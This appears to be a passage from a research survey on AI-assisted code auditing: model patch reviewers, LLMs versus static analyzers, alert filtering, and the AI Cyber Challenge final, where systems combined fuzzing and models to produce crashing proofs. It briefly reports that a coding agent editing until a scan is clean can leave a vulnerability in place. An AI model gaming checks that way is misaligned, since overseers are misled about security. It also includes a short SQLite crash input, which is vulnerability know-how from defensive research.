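Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of evidence. One was an organised summary of the changes, requirements and possible omissions, none of it checked by a tool. The other included the results of the official tests. The table shows the outcome for 122 attempts they had not used to design the experiment.

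| Reviewer | Faulty rejected, summary only | Correct rejected, summary only | Faulty rejected, with test results | Correct rejected, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

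With only the summary, the reviewers could barely tell faulty patches from correct ones. Reviewers that rejected more faulty patches also rejected more correct ones. When given test results, five of the six reviewers rejected more faulty patches and fewer correct ones.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the official tests also defined which patches were correct. The reviewers had in effect been given the answer, and the experiment measured whether they would use it. Even so, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 47% of the correct patches. In a related test, small models sometimes rejected a patch for failing the tests when the evidence they were given showed that it had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting a conventional program act on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

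An auditor wouldn't have the official tests, so Guo and colleagues also tried tests written by a model. They kept a test only if it failed on the code before the patch, which showed that it was sensitive to the missing behaviour. When they ran these tests on the patched code, the patch was faulty 82% of the time if the test still failed, but correct only 30% of the time if it passed.

Of the attempts in this set that changed any code, about 30% were correct and 70% faulty. A failing test therefore raised the chance of a fault from about 70% to 82%, while a passing test left the chance of a correct patch at roughly 30%. The samples are small, and the percentages could come from counts as low as 9 of 11 and 3 of 10. But the result agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that a pass from an agent's own tests was nearly uninformative.

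The full procedure ran static checks and the new tests first, then passed undecided cases to Llama 3.1 8B. It rejected 76% of the faulty patches but also 66% of the correct ones. Of the 21 correct patches it rejected, 19 were undecided cases that had gone to the model. A stronger model might do better on those cases, since all six in the experiment were old or small by the standards of late 2026. The more basic problem is that a reliable test was usually missing, and letting the model run code does not provide one.

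### Execution as a filter on suspected faults

Execution is most clearly useful when the model already has a specific suspected fault to test. He and colleagues tested GLM-5 on 142 pairs of small Java programs, one with a fault and one without, and pointed it to the suspicious line. The model had to write an input that triggered the fault, and a separate program ran it and checked the result. The checks confirmed all 142 real faults. The model also submitted attempts for 138 of the 142 harmless versions, and all of them failed. The programs come from a synthetic test suite, so results on larger programs would probably be less clear-cut.

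Other experiments that withheld execution also suggest that it helps, but they changed other conditions too or studied a different task. *CheckerBench* (2026) concerns agents that write new rules for static analyzers. When the agents could see the results of running their rules, 2 of 78 sampled alerts were false alarms, compared with 16 of 64 when they could not. The runs also differed in date, context limit and how isolated the agents were, so execution may not account for the whole difference.

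*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers, running the accompanying code where there is any. On 28 papers with code, removing execution raised the rate of false support, where the system accepts a claim it should not, from 6.5% to 8.0%. Wrongly accepting a claim would correspond to missing a fault in an audit, so this is weak evidence that execution can reduce misses too, given that the difference is only 1.5 points across 28 papers.

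A security audit of mobile network software separates the two effects most clearly. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) reports results as the researchers added one stage at a time. The first agent found 15 of 22 known vulnerabilities and raised 62 false alarms. A second agent compared each suspected flaw with the specification, which reduced the false alarms to 19. A third wrote and ran an input for each remaining suspected flaw, which reduced the false alarms to 12.

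Reading against the specification removed 43 false alarms and execution removed 7, although the second agent had probably already removed the easiest ones. The last 12 remained because the system counted any crash as success, and some inputs had triggered a different flaw earlier in the program.

Recall stayed at 15 of the 22 known vulnerabilities throughout. Requiring a working input can discard real vulnerabilities, but here it kept all 15 that the first agent had found. It couldn't recover the other seven, because the system only ran code to test flaws the first agent already suspected.

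## Benchmark comparisons of model review and static analyzers

A static analyzer, unlike the execution step in the mobile network audit, can search code the model did not flag and doesn't need an input that triggers the fault. Its value to an audit depends on how many of its findings the model would have missed.

### How an analyzer traces data

Many security analyzers use taint tracking. They mark data from outside the program as tainted at its source, follow it through the code, and raise an alert if it reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, discuss an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs for testing analyzers. In shortened form:

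```
String param = request.getHeader("name");    // source
param = URLDecoder.decode(param, "UTF-8");
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", param);
String bar = (String) map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);    // sink
```

The sender of the web request controls the header, so `param` is tainted. Analyzers usually don't analyze the code of library functions such as `decode`, but rely on a summary, which is a hand-written rule for how taint passes through the function. The code then puts the tainted text into the map and takes a value out, and the last line runs that value as part of a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both report a command injection.

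This warning is a false alarm, because the program stores the tainted text under `keyB` but retrieves the harmless text under `keyA`. The analyzers raise it because they don't track the keys separately. Approximations like this keep them fast enough for large programs.

Analyzers miss vulnerabilities for similarly mechanical reasons. If `decode` had no summary, the trace would stop at the second line, and the analyzer would report nothing even if the program ran the tainted text. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, explain that a summary can also cover some of a function's outputs and omit others. They found that ordinary-looking edits can remove an alert without removing the vulnerability, so a coding agent that edits until the scan is clean may leave the vulnerability in place. Sometimes the analyzer has no suitable rule. *Security of LLM-generated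 Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covered only some of the weakness types under study.

None of these misses happens because the code looks right. The model in the Django case erred by taking a familiar name in its usual sense, whereas an analyzer can miss a fault that any reader would notice. This is good reason to expect their errors to be only weakly correlated, but checking that requires running both on the same code and comparing their findings.

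### What each finds in the same code

Many studies don't report how many faults a static analyzer finds that a model misses, or the reverse. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.75 to 0.80 for three models and 0.26 to 0.55 for SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code. The paper recommends using both kinds of tool, but separate scores cannot show whether either kind finds faults the other misses. If a model finds 80 of 100 faults and an analyzer finds 40, the analyzer could add anywhere from 0 to 20 faults to the model's findings.

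Some comparisons also put analyzers at a disadvantage. In *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (2026), two analyzers found almost nothing in isolated snippets, which lack the surrounding program the tools need to trace data. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that a model found three of four known vulnerabilities in WordPress plugins and Semgrep found none, but Semgrep was using only its free rules.

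*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison. It tested two coding agents and four analyzers on projects containing 265 known vulnerabilities. The agents could run commands but mostly searched and read the source.

| Tool | C and C++ vulnerabilities found (of 110) | Java vulnerabilities found (of 155) | Precision |
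|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 | 99 | 46% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 127 | 31% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 | 3% |
| SpotBugs | not applicable | 23 | 2% |
| Semgrep | 0 | 7 (of 105) | 0.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | not applicable | 0% |

The analyzers added little to these results because model-based tools also found most of the vulnerabilities that the analyzers did. For path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted directory, CodeQL found at most three vulnerabilities that no other tool did. The comparison may slightly understate what CodeQL would add to a coding agent, because one of the model-based tools runs CodeQL.

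Agents and analyzers often missed the same fault for different reasons. In one case, a Linux function allocated memory by calling `nlmsg_new` and returned without freeing it. CodeQL had no rule that `nlmsg_new` allocates memory. Codex and Claude Code searched the file of more than 17,000 lines but never identified `nlmsg_new` as an allocator.

Li and colleagues then supplied a list of each project's functions for allocating and freeing memory. With the list, CodeQL found 28 of 50 memory leaks, up from 3, while Codex found 45, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. Both kinds of tool had therefore missed leaks because they lacked project knowledge, much as every reviewer had missed the rule on medical codes. Many of CodeQL's 22 remaining misses occurred because its built-in queries treat any object stored in a field or global variable as one that other code will free.

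File length seems to affect the tools' errors differently. The agents tended to miss faults in longer files, while IRIS and INFERROI, two systems that combine a model with conventional analysis, were largely unaffected.

A comparison by the company Snyk is much more favourable to analyzers. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, tested tools on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Snyk Code, the company's own analyzer, found 89, and Claude Code's security review with Opus 5 found 85. Together they found 101, of which Claude Code missed 16 and Snyk Code missed 12. The best pair of model-based tools found 89.

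Even in these results, the misses overlap somewhat. Snyk Code missed 19, Claude Code missed 23, and both missed 7. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 4, but with such small numbers the difference could be chance.

Snyk Code added findings partly because Claude Code's built-in review prompt limits what the model reports. The prompt excludes one class of vulnerability and requires extremely high confidence for two others. In those three classes, Snyk Code found 18 of 20 vulnerabilities and Claude Code found 9. When Tal and colleagues repeated the test on 19 of the applications with an ordinary audit prompt, Opus 5 found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities and Snyk Code added only 5. Much of the model's apparent failure to detect vulnerabilities was therefore due to a reporting policy, as in Dong's experiment, where a model graded many of the faults it found as minor.

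Snyk's employees built the test set, and four of the applications were their own earlier work. A tool got credit only for reporting the right lines, usually both the source and the sink, which suits an analyzer that traces data between them. OpenAI's Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol reported the right file for 80 vulnerabilities but met the line requirement for only 34. Many of the vulnerabilities were planted or came from demonstration programs. Li and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for an old C project with its own memory functions, but an analyzer with good rules for a common web framework may do considerably better.

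### Label errors and training data

A benchmark's list of faults can favour the tool that helped create it. The most extreme case is *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which used Snyk Code's own findings as the reference. Snyk Code scored 100% by definition, and models received no credit for finding faults that Snyk Code had missed.

Tal and colleagues' newer list doesn't come from any tool's findings, but it is still incomplete. They confirmed at least seven vulnerabilities that model-based tools had reported but that neither the list nor Snyk Code's results included. Six passed through third-party code, and four crossed from the server into the user's browser. Taint tracking often stops in both of these places. Li and colleagues counted alerts as false if they involved a known vulnerable file but didn't match a known vulnerability. Some of those alerts may also be real, so the precision figures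 in the table are probably a little too low.

Labels taken automatically from security fixes can be wrong, because a fix may also change harmless functions. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used PrimeVul, a dataset whose creators removed duplicates and validated the labels. PrimeVul pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and models rarely judge both correctly. A model that flags every function would find all the vulnerable ones but judge no pair correctly.

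Li and colleagues took their 265 vulnerabilities from public benchmarks. They disabled internet search, but the models may have seen the vulnerabilities or their fixes during training, which would raise the agents' recall and make the analyzers look less useful as a second check. They also tested the tools on another 24 projects or modules, using code versions newer than the models' reported training cutoffs for 21 of them. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities those versions contain, so the researchers could measure false-alarm rates but not recall. For Codex, 9% of the alerts on C and C++ code were false, compared with 74% for Claude Code and 86% for CodeQL. Codex labelled the alerts, including its own, although people checked a sample and agreed with 94% of the labels.

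The planted vulnerabilities in Tal and colleagues' test are harder to memorise, but some of the models under test may have been used to help plant them. An analyzer's results can also improve once its developers know the answers. Snyk updated a rule after the team disclosed the seven extra vulnerabilities, and its analyzer now finds one of them.

### When the model filters the alerts

Most systems that combine model review with static analyzers use the model to dismiss false alarms, a task the AI Cyber Challenge also set. Xiong and Zhang ran four analyzers on the OWASP Benchmark, and at least one of them flagged more than 92% of the harmless programs. The best agent reduced this share to 6.3%. Many of the false alarms came from several analyzers at once, so a vote among the analyzers wouldn't have removed them. In an industrial study at Tencent, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection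 with LLMs* (2026), the best methods eliminated 94% to 98% of false alarms.

These gains don't seem to depend on memorised benchmarks. Xiong and Zhang also tested Claude Sonnet 4 on C and C++ alerts from after its training cutoff. It identified 95.5% of the false alarms when run as an agent, compared with 36.4% when given a single prompt. Most of the improvement came from the agent's ability to move between files and work in several steps.

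When a model filters a static analyzer's alerts, the analyzer still searches the code independently, but the model decides which alerts to dismiss and can make mistakes. Xiong and Zhang found that agents that removed false alarms aggressively could also suppress real vulnerabilities. Some evaluations are too small to detect this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (2025) describes a model-based filter that raised the precision of a CodeQL query from 4% to 33% without losing a real bug, but the alerts included only one real bug.

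Its successor, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), compares ways of deciding which warnings to dismiss. The test used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. In a system called Evident, a model writes a small program that supplies the context missing from the warning, and a conventional analyzer, Frama-C, checks whether the error can occur in that program. Evident dismisses the warning only if Frama-C rules the error out. With each of four models, it dismissed between 49% and 64% of the false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. When the models decided on their own, each dismissed some confirmed bugs.

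Evident still depends partly on the model. If the model's program leaves out something the real kernel can do, Frama-C could correctly rule out the error in that program, and Evident would discard a real bug. The researchers therefore restrict what the model can write, and loosening those restrictions caused Evident to miss bugs. Evident lost none of 40 bugs, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%.

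### Models that reject correct code

A model that examines alerts can also make the opposite mistake of confirming false ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether it met the requirement. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the longest also required a fix if the answer was no.

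On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct solutions with the shortest prompt and 73% with the longest, while the share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejections of correct code rose less, from 26% to 36%. Almost half of all the wrong rejections were for an alleged general logic error, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain. The prompt had a large effect, although some rejections may have come from reasonable readings of vague tasks, and the models are no longer the newest.

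Suppose an analyzer raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are real, and a model confirms an alert whenever it rejects the flagged code. With GPT-4o's error rates, the shortest prompt would keep about 20 real alerts and 21 false ones. The longest would keep all 20 real alerts and 59 false ones, so precision would fall from about a half to a quarter. The longest prompt would almost never miss a real fault, but it would leave most of the false alerts in place. An agent that then acts on the confirmed alerts may also break correct code.

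Jin and Chen reduced this bias by running the original code and the model's proposed fix on the same tests. If the original passed and the fix either made no difference or failed, their program reversed the model's rejection. On MBPP, another set of tasks, the average share of correct solutions rejected fell from 69% to 29%. The tests included the benchmark's own, which determine whether a solution counts as correct, so the improvement would probably be smaller in an audit without a reliable test suite.

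Models do not always lean towards confirming alerts. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check individual warnings that a function lacked some safeguard, it rejected 45% of the true ones. A model that flags too much when judging whole functions may still dismiss real flaws when judging particular alerts, so an audit needs to measure both false alarms and missed flaws with the prompt it will actually use.

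### When the model writes the rules

Another approach uses the model to fill the gaps in the analyzer's rules. The best-known example is IRIS, which appeared in 2024. *vEcho* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. The model labels functions in the project and its libraries as sources or sinks.
2. CodeQL uses these labels to search for paths from a source to a sink.
3. The model examines each path and dismisses those it considers false alarms.

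According to *Less Is More* (2026), IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 vulnerabilities in a benchmark of Java projects, compared with 27 for CodeQL alone. When Li and colleagues tested the tools on 105 vulnerabilities from the same benchmark, IRIS with GPT-4 found 43, CodeQL 17 and Claude Code 82. Replacing GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5.4 reduced IRIS's alerts from 801 to 443, but also reduced the number of vulnerabilities it found from 43 to 33. They conclude that IRIS's fixed workflow limits its recall more than the model does.

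In the second step of IRIS, CodeQL still traces data independently of the model, so it can follow data through many files and find a path the model would never have noticed. But the model chooses the sources and sinks, so CodeQL won't start a trace from a source the model doesn't recognise. Labelling is still easier than a full audit, because the model has to decide what one function does, not whether a whole program is safe. IRIS also goes through all the project's functions instead of choosing the suspicious ones. LLMDFA, which infers sources and sinks from a few examples, found only 1 of 39 Java vulnerabilities with GPT-5.4. Most of its misses occurred because its labels didn't match the functions the project used. The third step of IRIS has the same weakness as any filter.

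Some later systems have the model write or refine the queries too. *Less Is More* and *QLCoder* (2025) both describe IRIS as limited to labelling sources and sinks for ready-made queries. In QLCoder, an agent writes the complete CodeQL query. In *ARQ* (2026), an agent refines queries for C and C++. The paper points out that tracing data from source to sink doesn't capture most memory faults, which depend on when the program frees an object and which pointers still refer to it.

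Writing whole queries allows more kinds of search but gives the model more to get wrong. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) describes MoCQ, in which a model writes queries from examples of vulnerabilities. On a test set of 297 vulnerabilities, its queries for the analyzer Joern found 236 and raised 147 false alarms. Its CodeQL queries found 172 and raised 319 false alarms, partly because CodeQL's query language is more complex. KNighter, another system in Li and colleagues' comparison, writes rules from past repairs and found none of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities. In 13 cases, its rules included the right functions but were too specific to the original repair. However, people can inspect a written rule, and the analyzer will apply it the same way every time.

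### When the model receives the analyzer's output as evidence

In the third arrangement, the model still audits the code, but its prompt includes the analyzer's findings. Liu and Gao tested whether models check such findings. They built a simple analyzer that lists risky operations in a function and the safeguards around them, and gave models the same functions with no findings, true findings or false findings. A false finding could be a false assurance, such as a claim that line 12 checks whether an index is negative when it only contains `return -1`, or a false alarm, which denies that an existing check is there.

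True notes changed accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance. False assurances did more harm. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it.

The models' answers suggest why. After a false alarm, deepseek-chat usually looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each note in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually detect the false assurances but often didn't check them during the audit.

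A model can thus adopt an analyzer's errors. If an incomplete rule leads the analyzer to report that a value is safe, the model may stop examining it. A clean scan might have a similar effect, although Liu and Gao didn't test that. They used artificial false notes and showed the models each function in isolation, so the size of the effect in a real audit is uncertain.

Prompting the model to treat assurances as unverified looked promising at first but failed in a second test. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the model which notes the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

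Correct alerts don't necessarily help either. In one setup, Tal and colleagues required Claude Code to run Snyk Code and gave it the results. Claude Code reported 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities, although Snyk Code alone had found 89. Claude Code's average recall per application was 75%, compared with 76% for the same setup without Snyk Code. The model left out many of the correct findings it had received, perhaps partly because the review prompt was restrictive.

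Reporting the analyzer's alerts separately avoids this loss but leaves more alerts to check. Snyk Code and the strongest Claude Code setup together produced 539 findings, 174 of which corresponded to 101 known vulnerabilities. Most of the other findings belonged to classes outside the benchmark, such as hardcoded passwords, and auditors could turn off the rules for any classes they don't need.

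## The AI Cyber Challenge: seven systems judged on the same code

All seven systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge combined language models with conventional tools and worked on the same code under the same rules. In the scored round, which began on 26 June 2025, the systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing vulnerabilities in programs such as curl, Wireshark and Apache Tika, without human help. DARPA announced the results that August.

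Zhang and colleagues, many of whom belonged to the winning team, count 48 scored tasks with 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. In 16 tasks, a system received a whole codebase to search. In the other 32, it also received a recent change, and only vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed counted. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

Together the teams found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

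The table lists the finalists by total score. Most of the points not shown came from patches and from correctly linking patches to vulnerabilities.

| System (team) | How it searched for vulnerabilities | Discovery points | Points for judging static-analyzer reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Several fuzzers and model-based components that share inputs | 79.6 | 6.0 | 392.8 |
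| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | Fuzzing, plus an agent that writes triggering inputs | 52.4 | 1.0 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | Agents that work through a list of suspected bugs, plus fuzzing | 54.3 | 4.9 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | Many model-based strategies, plus a standard fuzzer | 52.3 | 6.2 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | Extended fuzzers and agents, with 53 components in the whole system | 47.8 | 8.5 | 135.9 |
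| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | Fuzzing, with models writing starting inputs | 70.1 | 9.7 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | Fuzzing, with models voting on suspected bugs to patch | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

### A crash as the test of discovery

A system earned discovery points only by submitting a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the target crash. The organisers ran the input through a harness, a small program that passes data to part of the target. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a core member of the BugBuster team, explains that any crash counted, including a sanitizer error, a timeout or running out of memory.

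A proof can be very short. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe a real bug that their system found in the SQLite database, which was a target in the 2024 semifinal. One statement triggers it:

```
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t
  USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
```

SQLite's text-search module reads these options in pairs, a name followed by a value. The statement gives a name without a value, so the code reads past the end of the list and crashes. Anyone can check the finding by running the statement, without trusting the system that produced it.

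The rule also excluded faults that only produce wrong output, such as Django's two-digit year. It covered slightly more in Java, because Java's sanitizers also report some security faults that cause no crash, such as running an attacker's command. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects had no harness. The organisers also held a working proof for each planted vulnerability, so the 86% is recall on faults that an input can trigger.

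Even when an input can trigger a fault, the fault may not show up in every run. One fault in systemd caused a crash only on the second execution. The organisers ran proofs 100 times by default, but systems that tried each input once discarded valid proofs of this fault. Detecting another fault, an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, required a sanitizer that some teams had left out. Several teams included it, but only Buttercup handled the fault correctly.

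A team could submit a patch without its own proof of the fault. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, and a correct patch earned up to 6 points, compared with 2 for a proof. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse could therefore submit patches for faults they suspected but could not trigger. These three had the lowest patch accuracy, between 23% and 33%, while the other four systems reached at least 75%.

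Patching without a proof may have contributed to this gap, but there are other explanations. Lacrosse submitted only three patches. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors by RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain to bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that a programming error made their system submit many patches without testing them against known proofs.

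A patch that stops the crash can still be wrong. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code the organisers' proofs and asked it to write patches. Human experts judged 20 (38%) of the 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests to be incorrect. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of the picture. Others stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting its cause.

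### Two ways to produce a crashing input

The first approach was fuzzing with help from models. Besides writing starting inputs, models in four systems helped when a fuzzer could not reach some of the code. An agent worked out which condition was blocking the fuzzer and wrote an input that satisfied it. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also had models describe the target's input format, so the system could generate files the program would accept.

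In the second approach, a model looked for suspicious code and wrote an input aimed at it. FuzzingBrain's simplest strategy for a recent change works like this:

1. The model receives the change, the harness's source code and advice on which faults the sanitizer can detect.
2. It writes a Python script that creates a test file.
3. The system runs the harness on that file.
4. If nothing crashes, the model receives the output and a summary of the code that ran, and tries again.

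After five failed attempts, the system switches to another model. The prompt includes the fact that the change introduces a vulnerability, which an ordinary auditor wouldn't know.

This loop mainly confirms suspected faults, but five systems also passed the model's failed inputs to their fuzzers. An input that reaches the right function with the wrong value is a good starting point for random changes, which may expose a fault the model had not identified.

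Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also passed information from the fuzzer to the model. They gave the model coverage data showing which code the fuzzer had not yet reached. If an input reached a suspicious line without causing a crash, the system passed it to an agent to trigger the fault.

A fuzzer that relies too heavily on a model's suspicions may miss the same bugs the model does. Part of Atlantis guards against this in how it chooses inputs to alter. For each suspected bug, a model lists lines that must run before the bug can occur. The fuzzer makes half of its choices using a score that favours inputs reaching more of those lines, and a quarter from inputs that reach at least one. It makes the last quarter completely at random, independently of the model's list, partly because the model may be wrong.

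### What plain fuzzing found and missed

All seven systems ran fuzzers, so their results alone can't separate the contribution of fuzzing from that of the models. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted vulnerabilities afterwards, with no model involved. Each harness got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, in three separate runs, and a vulnerability counted if any run found it. Combining these results with the competition's gives the following:

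| Language | Planted | Found by plain fuzzing | Missed by plain fuzzing, found by a finalist | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found 75% of the C vulnerabilities but only 17% of the Java ones. The Java programs often expected highly structured input, such as XML, and came with poorer starting files. Many of their faults were also timeouts or memory exhaustion, which fuzzers handle badly.

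Six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these finds to the models. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which consisted mostly of basic fuzzing and model-based components, all found several of them. Triggering some of the vulnerabilities required a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, and triggering others required text that still matched a pattern after decoding or decompression. Random changes to an input rarely satisfy such conditions, but a model can read them in the source and construct a suitable input.

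Of the 22 extra vulnerabilities, 15 were in tasks that supplied a recent change. The models may have done so well on these partly because the change showed where to look. An auditor has the same advantage when reviewing a pull request, but not when searching a whole codebase.

The seven bugs that neither approach found show the limits of both. The two in C required inputs that survived several steps of encryption or similar arithmetic, and the models made mistakes in those steps. Most of the five in Java were hidden behind another bug. In one PDF harness, the fuzzer kept hitting an easy timeout and never reached the deeper bugs.

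The fuzzing experiment was easier in some ways than the competition, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses known to reach a vulnerability and didn't have to manage dozens of tasks at once. It shows that models find faults that fuzzing misses. Auditors also need to know how many faults fuzzing adds to model review, which the experiment can't show because it had no matching run in which a model only read the code.

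### Which component got the credit

Kim and colleagues of Team Atlanta used Atlantis's logs to trace 118 verified proofs to the components that produced them, which gives some indication of what fuzzing contributed. The ordinary fuzzer supplied with each task produced 58 (49%), and sample inputs that came with the projects produced another 9. The component that relied most heavily on models produced 7.

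These figures are counts of proofs rather than distinct vulnerabilities, and one harness accounted for 18 of the proofs. Counting harnesses instead reduces this distortion. Of the 48 harnesses with at least one verified proof, the ordinary fuzzer was the only component to succeed on 23, and the most model-heavy component was the only one to succeed on 3. More than one component succeeded on 9.

The design of Atlantis accounts for some of the low overlap, so the components' strengths may differ less than the overlap suggests. Once Atlantis has triggered a suspected bug, its directed fuzzing stops aiming at that bug. The logs are also incomplete, and they credit only the component that produced the final input. If a model wrote a file that reached a difficult function and the fuzzer then changed one byte and caused a crash, the logs credited only the fuzzer.

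FuzzingBrain's team reports almost the opposite result. In the unscored practice rounds before the final, its model-based strategies found nearly all the proofs, and its fuzzer found only one or two. The system used just one basic fuzzer, and most of its proofs appeared within the first 30 minutes, so a slower fuzzer might have found some of the same bugs later. The two results probably reflect which component in each system found a bug first more than which one could find it.

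### BugBuster's second place

BugBuster came second on discovery even though it used models only in supporting roles. It ran three kinds of fuzzer on a large scale and drew on inputs from past public vulnerabilities. Models wrote scripts to generate starting inputs and helped choose suitable files for unfamiliar projects. The team spent about $1,100 on models in the final, compared with $29,400 for Atlantis. lkmidas explains that the team chose simple, stable methods because the system had to run for days without anyone to restart it.

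This is evidence that a system built around fuzzing can compete with systems that rely much more on models. However, BugBuster scored 49.1 discovery points on C, close to Atlantis's 52.6, but only 21.1 on Java. RoboDuck, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most agentic design, led on Java with 31.6. This difference between languages matches the plain fuzzer's results, which were good on C and poor on Java.

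The order of the tasks also helped BugBuster. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and many of the vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing could find were in Wireshark, systemd and the network proxy shadowsocks, which appeared from the third phase onward. The organisers had intended these projects mainly to test patching and duplicate detection. RoboDuck and Buttercup stopped making progress after the third or fourth phase, and FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day. BugBuster kept running, so it could collect points on tasks that suited fuzzing while several rivals were inactive.

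Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes both Lacrosse and the system that came second on discovery as keeping traditional fuzzing at the core of their search for proofs, yet Lacrosse came last on discovery. Its main scheduler ran out of memory early on and never recovered.

### Judging static-analyzer reports

The organisers also sent out 13 reports in the format that static analyzers use, 8 valid and 5 invalid. BugBuster and Artiphishell relied mainly on a model's judgment. BugBuster assessed 10 reports correctly and scored 9.7 points, while Artiphishell assessed 9 correctly and scored 8.5. Atlantis and Buttercup, which accepted a report only if they had matching evidence such as a crash, scored 6.0 and 1.0.

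These results don't show that a model's opinion is more reliable than a crash. A system that called every report valid would have been right on 8 of the 13, only one or two fewer than the best systems. The scoring also penalised systems for not answering. Failing to find a crash doesn't prove that a report is false, so Atlantis and Buttercup never rejected any reports and could score only on the 8 valid ones. Buttercup gave a single answer, which was correct.

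BugBuster's score may not come from model judgment alone either. According to lkmidas, it first checked whether a report matched a bug it had already found, and consulted a model only if there was no match. Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly from the submitted code, say it consulted the model first and used crashes when the model was uncertain.

Atlantis made two mistakes, both by matching a crash to an invalid report. Execution showed that the crashes were real, but not whether they were the faults the reports described. A model made that decision. Kim and colleagues tested this step on 292 pairs of reports and crashes. The model correctly matched 50 of the 58 pairs that belonged together and wrongly matched 5 of the 234 that did not.

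### What the total scores measured

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than second-placed Buttercup, but only about a fifth of its points came from discovery. Zhang and colleagues consider system stability the main cause of the gap between teams. Atlantis was the only one of the top three to keep scoring through all seven phases.

Buttercup and RoboDuck probably failed because of a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. BugBuster came sixth overall because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. Even Atlantis failed silently on every task from one Java project, Apache POI. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran just plain fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

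Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, with only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain out of order. Model use may have helped, but a system that crashes also stops spending money, so comparing budgets reveals little about why some teams scored higher.

A high score shows that a design can work on real software, because a system can't earn discovery points with a convincing but false report, but a low score could result from a weak method, a full disk or a poor submission strategy. To measure what each method contributed, the organisers would have had to run the same system with its fuzzers or its models switched off. Zhang and colleagues judged that too expensive for their study.

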